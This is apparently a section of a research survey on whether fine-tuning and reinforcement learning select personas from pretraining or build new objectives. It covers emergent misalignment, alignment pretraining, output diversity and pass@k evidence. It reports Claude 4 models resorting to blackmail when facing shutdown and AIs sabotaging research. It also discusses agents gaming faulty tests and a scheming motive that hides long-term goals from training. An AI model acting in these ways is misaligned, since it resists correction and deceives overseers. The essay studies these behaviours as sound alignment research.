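The superficial alignment hypothesis understates how much fine-tuning can affect the positions a model takes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these positions through the post-training of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

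Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became hardly any more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views. The researchers think the neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, which had written the chatbot's side of the WildChat conversations.

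Preference training on two widely used datasets usually changed much less. On abortion, none of the three algorithms tested moved any position by more than 13 points, but support for action on climate change rose by 27 points under one of them, SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values.

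Bhatia and colleagues wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the smaller Llama model's support by 53 points. When the preferred answers opposed it, the model moved only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main position. They say DPO's training signal is strongest when the model already tends to give the preferred answer. Another algorithm, PPO, changed support by at most two points, probably because it penalises moving away from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

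These results fit selection fairly well. Reweighting should be quick at first, and a position the model already takes often should be easier to strengthen than a rare one. But any base model trained on political arguments can support, oppose or stay neutral on immigration, so the experiment shows how post-training selects among familiar positions and would probably not reveal a new objective. It also suggests that later training can change values acquired early in post-training if the data differ enough.

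### Measuring what training adds

To distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, which adds a new one, researchers have tried to measure how much useful information a model absorbs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure based on the model's errors while it learns. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits, so a less expected answer has a higher loss. The excess description length (EDL) is

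EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose the losses on four training examples are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.5 bits, for a total of 8 bits. The finished model's loss on new examples averages 1 bit, so its loss on four of them would total 4 bits, and the EDL is 8 − 4 = 4 bits. If the training answers were random, the model could memorise them, but it would do no better on new examples and the EDL would be about zero.

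In elicitation, each additional example should contribute less than the last, so the EDL per example falls steadily. In teaching, it may rise for a while. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a task that a model can do only after it has seen all of the task's separate parts. If there are 100 parts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. Examples become more useful as the model sees the last missing parts, and further examples then add little.

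Donoway and colleagues also tested whether earlier knowledge causes the difference. They first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then trained them on the target task. The models needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

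This comes closest so far to measuring whether an ability was already present, but it covers only the moment when the measured training starts. If researchers measure only reinforcement learning, an ability that supervised fine-tuning had just taught would look like one the model already had. To tell whether an ability came from pretraining, researchers have to start measuring at the base model.

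EDL per example can also drop misleadingly early in training as the model learns the format of the answers, and the result depends on the training algorithm. Donoway and colleagues developed the theory for supervised fine-tuning and have not yet extended it to reinforcement learning, where the dispute over new objectives matters most. EDL measures only how much a model's predictions improve, not how the model makes them, so a low value could mean that training selected an existing persona or that it added a short rule connecting existing parts.

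### Chess puzzles and unfamiliar codes

Experiments on difficult skills show that fine-tuning can't only be eliciting abilities the base model already has. *The persona selection model* describes a common view among developers that post-training adds little that is fundamentally new. For example, a base model that has read both good and bad code may be able to write good code but often write worse code because bad code is common. Training then makes the good code more likely. Marks and colleagues say the extent to which this view is true is very poorly understood, and they cite one experiment that supports it and one that counts against it.

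In a chess-puzzle experiment by Donoway and colleagues (2025), a model seemed to learn a new skill. Guo and colleagues (2025), however, found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes unlike those common in their pretraining data. The difference might come from the pretraining text, which contains many chess games and, by design, little about the unfamiliar schemes. But the experiments also used different models and tasks, and a failure to learn shows only that the training used was not enough.

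Other chess experiments suggest that teaching takes more data than elicitation usually does. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (Fauber, 2024) used 1,000 to a million examples to teach the rules of chess to very small language models, with 28 million and 125 million weights. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems.

Reinforcement learning alone was less effective. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), every model trained on chess this way stopped improving far below expert level. The paper attributes this to the models' weak understanding of chess after pretraining, which reinforcement learning alone might not overcome. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, researchers therefore gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised training in chess first. Reinforcement learning then improved its moves considerably,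 and measurements after the supervised stage helped predict the final result. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes another way to supply the missing knowledge, which is to train a language model on analysis from the chess engine Stockfish.

All of these experiments concern skills, which fine-tuning can add under both accounts. Learning better moves doesn't change a simulated grandmaster's goals, and the difficulty of learning a code is weak evidence of how hard it would be to learn a new goal.

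### Misaligning and realigning a model

Reversing fine-tuning is another way to test whether it leaves the original behaviour in place. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They also ran the opposite order. They trained a single rank-1 adapter and, separately, rank-32 adapters throughout the model, and repeatedly tested the models on the usual eight questions.

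Rao and colleagues found that a misaligned model could be realigned quickly, but this depended largely on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. With that difference in length, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned when they trained it on the risky advice again. The misalignment therefore seemed extremely shallow at first. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. They don't explain why the difference in length had such a large effect.

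Even a reliable, rapid reversal would fit both accounts. The aligned persona may have survived the harmful training and needed only a little evidence to regain its weight, or the harmful training may have added a small mechanism that was easy to switch off. In a rank-1 update, for instance, reducing one of its two vectors to zero removes the whole change, whatever the update did.

Quick reversal would be stronger evidence that an old trait had survived in a population of flies without new mutations than in a fine-tuned model. If selection in the opposite direction quickly restored the trait in the flies, some of them must have kept the alleles for it. A gradient can rebuild a behaviour from examples even if no copy of it survived. To test whether the old persona had survived, researchers could compare how quickly a misaligned model returned to its original character with how quickly it learned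 a different, equally harmless one. If it returned to the original much faster, that would suggest the model had kept something of it.

### Sudden changes during training

Turner and colleagues also reported that the model switched abruptly from aligned to misaligned behaviour during rank-1 training. Rao and colleagues looked for this transition by comparing the adapter's weights five training steps before and after each point. This measure is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. It rose sharply around step 200 in the first round of training, but the model's answers changed at a different time, and later rounds showed no such isolated spike.

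A sudden change in the answers may also come from how researchers count them. In these experiments, an answer counts as misaligned if another model gives it an alignment score below 30 out of 100. If the typical score fell steadily from 60 to 20, the share of misaligned answers would stay low for most of the decline and then rise quickly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses probabilities instead, and finds that the relationship between the first training step and later shifts was the same by step 20 as at step 375. The probabilities can therefore follow a consistent pattern long before the answers change much.

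### Why slow change would be better evidence

Under simple reweighting, the time a persona takes to dominate grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so the speed of fine-tuning can't show how common the persona was beforehand. Speed also can't rule out that fine-tuning built a new objective, because each gradient step changes the weights in a direction that immediately reduces the loss, and a few steps could form a simple new connection if the parts it joins already exist.

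Slow, late change would be better evidence for construction, especially if it differed between copies of the same base model trained on the same tasks, with only the example order and random seed varied. It would then resemble the late sweeps in the oxygen experiment, each of which appeared in only one population.

Differences between runs wouldn't be enough on their own to show that fine-tuning built a new objective. Drake and Eberstadt found misalignment in only four of five LoRA repeats, even though the persona was available in all five. In reinforcement learning, one copy of the model might also happen to produce a rare persona much earlier than the others and start receiving rewards for it. Researchers would therefore still need to search the base model for that persona.

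## Changing what pretraining supplies

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning selects existing personas or builds new objectives by pretraining base models on text about different characters and then giving them all the same post-training. If fine-tuning selects existing personas, the finished assistants should differ in ways that match the characters in their pretraining text, whereas if it builds new objectives, they should end up much alike. This test is more direct than searching a base model for persona directions, because researchers control which characters each model learns about.

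### Models that read about good and bad AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each that differed only in the writing about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed about 9% of that text, using a list of terms to filter out most writing about AI, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

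Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered the AI two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 situations that came from articles and podcasts, but not the 1,503 that came from a textbook. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices and includes two further models that received the bad-AI documents only late in training.

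| What the model read | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Finished assistant, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents in the last tenth of training | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad-AI documents after that | 74% | 68% | 43% |

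The good-AI documents had a large effect that survived post-training, as expected if fine-tuning selects existing personas. The effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because the researchers made five more models with these documents, adding them at other stages or to filtered text, and all six assistants ended between 7% and 14%. Such accidents can happen even within a single run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same insecure-code training to checkpoints from one pretraining run, whose text came in random order. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

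The effect of the bad-AI documents is harder to explain. The model trained on them throughout pretraining was worse than the unfiltered model before post-training but better afterwards, at 21% against 34%. *The persona selection model* cites Tice and colleagues as finding that descriptions of malign AIs lead to more malign assistants, but that holds only for the documents added late. In the simple mixture model, a bad persona that starts with more weight should also end with more. This reversal would make sense if the documents also made the bad persona more distinct, so that each good answer in post-training counted more heavily against it. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training can target a bad behaviour more easily when the model has already learned it well.

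In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 good-AI documents, another on 230,000 bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on good-AI documents did best and the one trained on bad-AI documents did worst, as expected, though the gaps were smaller. On most tests of chat behaviour, the good and bad documents gave similar results, at least as good as those with no documents. When the models acted as agents, their results did not differ significantly on average.

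OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents made AI alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, the documents gave the model a topic more than a character to adopt. The personality tests in *Alignment Pretraining* also suggest this. The good-AI documents made base models score lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy, but they hardly changed broad traits such as extraversion, and post-training removed most of the differences.

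### Why every model still became misaligned

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every dataset made all four broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining texts consistently protected against this. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on text about good AIs recommended that a hypothetical ruler of the world impose "absolute censorship".

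Taking bad AIs out of the pretraining text did not stop harmful fine-tuning from producing a bad assistant, which seems to count against selection. A selectionist can answer that the text still contained bad people. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, for example, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters of any kind. After the harmful fine-tuning, the model pretrained on filtered text said that men should hold most of the decision-making power, and the one pretrained on unfiltered text recommended car theft. These are human vices, although the questions were about gender roles and making money quickly, which encouraged such answers.

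The reply is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away almost any negative result, because the pretraining text will always still contain some villains. Testing it requires specifying which documents would change the result if removed.

Vetter and colleagues have gone some way towards this. They fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice and compared each with a twin trained on good advice. The harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusals, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. (Most of the features that changed had nothing obvious to do with alignment, and the method, like the one used on GPT-4o, can't find new ones.)

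They then steered the well-behaved models with 126 promising features, and about a fifth of these caused misalignment. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning had made at most 35% misaligned in any of the models. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never had such an effect.

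To see what kind of text these features reflect, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most. They found descriptions of villains on fan sites, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces about politics. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the four models were trained on these particular pages, but they were probably trained on many similar ones.

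If the selectionist's reply is right, a model pretrained without such documents should become less misaligned after the same harmful fine-tuning, or misaligned in a different style. Vetter and colleagues did not have the computing budget to test this, and the experiment would be awkward. For some features, no topic accounts for more than a tenth of the strongest documents, so the filter would have to remove a tone rather than a topic. A model pretrained without text about cruelty might also fail to learn the harmful advice, as the model in Nadaf's blocking experiment did.

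When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, human-written text produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Synthetic questions and answers with the same content reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with less than a tenth incoherent. Synthetic pairs made from random web pages still reached 4.0%, so the format or machine-written style seems to have some effect, but less than the content.

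Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. This would also explain the negative result in *Alignment Pretraining*. The pretraining data for all four models included many villains, and fine-tuning on harmful advice would have bound a villain persona to the assistant's role in each model.

If so, text that changes what the harmful examples imply about the assistant should work better than text that only describes good AIs. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this with an invented token. They trained a base model with 120 billion weights on documents in which AIs behaved badly in a "quarantine" mode marked by the token and normally otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

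On questions unlike the training data, 17% of this model's answers were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Using the same system prompts without the documents did not help. Documents about AIs going rogue also reduced the harm from fine-tuning on risky advice, even though they hardly discussed such advice. So pretraining-style text can limit how far the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread. But the result did not hold reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the misbehaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no new documents, worked at least as well.

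### Acting on a description

A model can also learn a behaviour from a description, without seeing an example. *The persona selection model* describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

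PSM predicts both results, because a statement about the assistant is evidence about its character, just as a demonstration is. But both behaviours were easy to learn. The models could presumably already write German and type hints, so the documents only had to link them to a name or a situation.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did the same with motives. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew. In test cases where the two motives led to different choices, the first copy followed the charter 90% of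 the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

This comes close to the ideal experiment, because identical fine-tuning led to opposite motives depending on the model's earlier training text. But the motives were easy to overturn. After 164 of the examples (2%) were replaced with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time.

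The mixture model predicts this result, though Baines and colleagues take it as a sign that such training is brittle. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 are evidence about which one the assistant has. If we treat the share of choices as a persona's weight, each of those 164 examples needs to lower the charter persona's odds by only about 2.5% to produce the fall from 90% to 13%.

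Other results from the same experiments fit a unified persona less well. The model that had largely stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. When the fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the remaining two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. Someone committed to the charter would follow all seven. The documents also had less effect under reinforcement learning. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and by 8 after reinforcement learning.

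### Stories, principles and test-like cases

Anthropic has used documents of this kind to change how Claude behaves. In one test, a fictional company is about to shut the model down, and the model has found out about an engineer's affair. Claude 4 models often responded with blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of chat, so that when the model had to act on its own it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

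The researchers trained a base model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. After some ordinary chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the stories and documents. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

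As an alternative, Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases much like the tests. Before this training, its rate of misbehaviour averaged 22% across three tests.

- Training on 30 million tokens of cases in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered it to 15%.
- When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, a similar amount of training lowered it to about 3%, and 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.
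- Only 3 million tokens of advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own worked as well as the 85 million.

The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. This makes sense if training examples are evidence about a character, because a dishonest but cautious character might turn down one chance to cheat but is less likely to give thoughtful reasons for honesty repeatedly. A simpler possible explanation is that an answer with reasons contains more for the model to learn.

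Tice and colleagues had less success with stories, finding fiction about virtuous AIs much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. Their models were far smaller than Anthropic's, and their stories contained a lot of plot and scenery. The Anthropic stories described the character's reasons and state of mind, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether that is why they worked.

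After the constitution training, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 did too. A model can apparently learn a detailed description of a persona without fully adopting it.

### Adding a character can mean building one

Filtering documents out of pretraining and adding them test different claims. If a model cannot develop a behaviour when its pretraining text lacks the corresponding kind of character, then the behaviour depends on that character being in the text. If adding a character changes the finished assistant, then post-training can draw on characters from pretraining, but the behaviour might have developed without the added one. Most of the positive results come from adding documents.

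Training on added documents changes weights by gradient descent, just as post-training does. No dispatcher had followed the invented charter before Baines and colleagues wrote about it, so training on their 190 million tokens must have built that motive, even if it drew on familiar ideas about fairness. Marks, Lindsey and Olah similarly describe Claude's constitution as an attempt to create a new archetype that post-training then draws out. Post-training could select a motive added this way, but the earlier training would still have had to build it.

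Developers now write some of the characters in pretraining data themselves, or have other models write them, so the construction of objectives has moved to an earlier stage of training. This is consistent with the selection account, which is about what post-training does. But it weakens one reason people find that account reassuring, which is that an assistant's aims should be familiar if they come from characters in human writing. Whether a motive counts as "already present" also depends on when developers add the text.

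Filtering avoids this difficulty, so it is the better way to test whether post-training can work without a character already learned in pretraining. But Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning in their post-training, so their filtered models were never trained on the kind of reward most likely to build a goal absent from the pretraining text.

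## Whether long reinforcement learning builds new objectives

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the selection account, because it can reward behaviour that no character in the pretraining text shows. Developers have also scaled up this kind of training, so it is riskier to rely on results from brief fine-tuning on written answers.

Most of the evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds anything new comes from mathematics and programming, because researchers can count the problems a model solves but have no good way to count its objectives. Skill is only a rough proxy for objectives, since a new goal might need no more than a short rule, but it shows how much reward can change a model.

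### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

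In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This held across several families of models. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the working behind correct answers to school problems that the models rarely got right, and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did enlarge the set of problems a model could solve.

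More recent models look similar. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions they started from, on physics and mathematics problems, and split each gain in accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, which means answering before the permitted number of tokens runs out
- reliability, which means being right more often among finished answers
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

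Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% of those solutions held up when the models tried again or Yang examined the answers. Under tight token limits, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Given far more tokens, the starting models closed most or all of the gap with the trained models without the training.

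Failing eight attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 20 tries has a 66% chance of failing all eight. The starting models may therefore have been able to solve some of the few problems that were apparently solved only after training. But those models had already learned long reasoning from stronger systems, so Yang's comparison can't show what reinforcement learning would add to a true base model.

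Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of it.

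The 4% figure does not measure how much training changed the model. The method needs the whole trained model to find the right tokens, and each one redirects what the base model writes next. The trained model made a few decisions that its base model would not have made. With the same opening, using the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices.

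### Reward can teach a model to route

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows in a small model how such decisions can arise. The model solves two types of problem in an invented arithmetic with scrambled symbols. It must either find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forwards, or find the starting number when given the result, which is easiest working backwards.

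After supervised training on both methods, the model chose between them at random. The researchers then trained it on harder problems, with a reward based only on whether its answers were right. It learned to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 60% for the forward method and about 50% for the backward method, and no model developed a new method.

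Krishnamurthy and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly refines what a model already has. The evidence is mixed on whether it builds new objectives. The model already had the methods, but reinforcement learning built a rule for choosing between them, which an engagement router would also need. This rule only served the task, so it wasn't a separate objective. The training also used LoRA and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which both limit how much the model can change.

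### Longer training and new combinations

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they examined was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues report that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that base models can't reach even with extensive sampling. But according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL's gains diminished after thousands of steps, and the model then stagnated or began to get worse. In Yang's comparison, a later version, ProRL v2, improved on physics at its own training limit because it finished its answers in time.

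A better-supported reply is that models can combine old skills into new ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught models functions such as f and g separately, withholding the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the ability transferred to new settings. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result in an artificial symbolic language, where the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had contained. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given many more attempts.

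This can happen without any new step. Suppose a solution needs six steps in the right order, and the base model makes each choice correctly 10% of the time. It then produces a complete solution about once in a million attempts. A two-step problem needs only about 100 attempts, so the model can learn from those problems first. If this practice raises its accuracy on each choice to 50%, it solves the six-step problem about once in 64 attempts. The low-oxygen flies surpassed their founders in much the same way, by combining alleles that the founders carried separately.

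Reward can do this only if some attempts succeed, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) uses this condition to reconcile the conflicting results by distinguishing the individual steps of a solution from the whole solution.

| Separate steps | Complete solutions | What reinforcement learning can do |
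|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Appear within a practical number of attempts | Make them more common |
| Reliable | Very rare or absent | Build the combination, if some attempts succeed |
| Missing or unreliable | Very rare or absent | Little, until other training supplies the steps |

In Qu's experiments with three small models, some models that had mastered every step still made no progress because complete solutions never appeared during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations of steps led to large gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

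Other work supports this division. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains with 128 attempts per problem only when pretraining had covered a task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming heavily, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion there. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had learned only the separate skills still did worse than its reinforcement-trained version with up to 512 attempts, while a model that had already memorised the combined task caught up by 32 attempts.

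Part of the remaining disagreement is about what to call a new skill. The model in *Select and Improve* also learned to chain more steps together. Krishnamurthy and colleagues class this as improving an old strategy, but Yuan and colleagues would call it a new skill. Either way, reinforcement learning can combine existing parts into something that no realistic search of the base model would find.

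### The variety that post-training removes

Selection on existing variation slows as the variation runs out, and post-training does make a model's answers less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, gave Olmo 3 models each prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared three versions built on the same 7-billion-weight base model. Think learned from long worked reasoning, Instruct from a broader mixture of examples, and RL-Zero from reinforcement learning alone. The table gives averages over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's diversity.

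| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity therefore disappears before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning can still have a large effect on a single task. On school mathematics, it alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct version. Some of the loss is harmless because wrong answers disappear. When only correct answers are counted, 38% of the loss remains on one programming benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions.

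The Think version's supervised examples came from just two teacher models. When the developers continued training from that stage on the broader Instruct examples, the model recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The new examples may have added new answers, but they may equally have revived answers that earlier training had made rare without removing.

With less variety, the fully trained model solves fewer problems when given many attempts. In the AIME experiment, it solved 61.4% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 67.5% for the base model with a few borrowed tokens. This is consistent with selection among existing solutions. So is the stagnation of ProRL, although a long training run can stall for many other reasons.

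Loss of diversity is a poor way to tell whether training selected an existing persona or built a new objective. On questions about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity, which may mean that fewer points of view remained. But a model that had acquired a new objective would also act more uniformly, because it would consistently do whatever served that objective.

### New knowledge is not a new goal

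*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that the knowledge a model gains through reinforcement learning with checkable answers belongs to the system, not to the people who wrote the pretraining text, even if all the parts come from that text. The argument uses a theory of knowledge that the psychologist Donald Campbell based on natural selection. In Campbell's view, knowledge grows through a process that produces variations blindly and keeps the ones that succeed. The paper argues that reinforcement learning with checkable answers is a real process of this kind. It cites GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to several Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open.

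The argument is reasonable about credit. A proof that nobody had found is new knowledge even if every step in it is familiar, just as a breed can be new although its alleles are old. The argument is weaker in calling the search "blind". A pretrained model has learned from people what a promising step looks like, so its attempts are far from random, and much of the discovery may come from that learning. The Erdős solutions are also a reason not to generalise from pass@k tests on small models to much stronger systems.

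None of this makes a new objective, since a model that can prove a new theorem will prove it for whoever asks.

The pass@k results can't rule out new objectives either, because each attempt is a single response, while an objective shows in a pattern of choices. Suppose a base model faces 20 different situations and, in each, takes the action that serves some goal 10% of the time. If the choices are independent, it serves the goal in all 20 with probability 10⁻²⁰, even though each action is easy to find by sampling. If the base model instead has a persona with that goal and a weight of 1%, it serves the goal in all 20 about 1% of the time. Researchers could look for this difference by having the base model continue many long stories, each with one character who faces all 20 choices, just as they allow more attempts when testing whether a model can solve a problem.

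### Selecting motives by what they do

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to think about objectives without assuming personas. It applies to cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside a model that influence its actions. A pattern may be a character's honesty, a habit of closing brackets in code or a plan to gain power. Reinforcement learning strengthens a pattern if the actions it causes earn reward.

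For example, a coding agent may earn reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that scores its work. Several quite different motives could produce the highest-scoring behaviour:

- The agent may want the reward itself, or something close to it, such as influence over how the model behaves after training.
- It may want something that it can get only after release, such as a world full of paperclips, and seek high scores so that training leaves this aim in place. The essay calls this scheming.
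- It may have a patchwork of narrower motives, each of which works in some of the training tasks.

The motive developers intend may score lower than all of these. If a test is faulty, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail it, while one that wants to pass will write whatever the test accepts.

Because these motives lead to the same behaviour in training, developers can't tell them apart from the scores. They would have to create a situation where the motives conflict. One proposal is to credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards, while one that wants lasting influence should refuse so that it doesn't give itself away.

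The essay's model combines reward with a prior, which covers everything that makes some motives more likely than others before reward takes effect. The prior favours scheming in one respect, because a great many long-term goals would lead to it. It also favours a patchwork of habits, which is faster because it needs less reasoning. Pretraining favours motives that people have. In these terms, the selection account is the claim that the prior from pretraining is strong enough to decide the outcome.

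The essay accepts that this prior still has a lot of influence. Many current models probably finish training without exploiting flaws that would have earned them more reward, because they never happened to try. But the essay predicts that pretraining will have less influence as reinforcement learning increases. Some developers penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, but Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning stage used no such penalty.

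### When reward-seeking could win

Some writers on AI alignment have turned this reasoning into a toy model, which asks when a rare habit of thinking about the reward will take over. Let q be the probability that the model reasons about how to get a high score. If it does, its average reward is a, and if it relies on skills specific to the task, its average reward is b. Its overall average is then

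qa + (1 − q)b.

Training raises q as long as a is greater than b. But the model also gets better at the task itself, so b rises and may reach a before q has grown much. With a single task, this will often keep a rare habit from becoming common.

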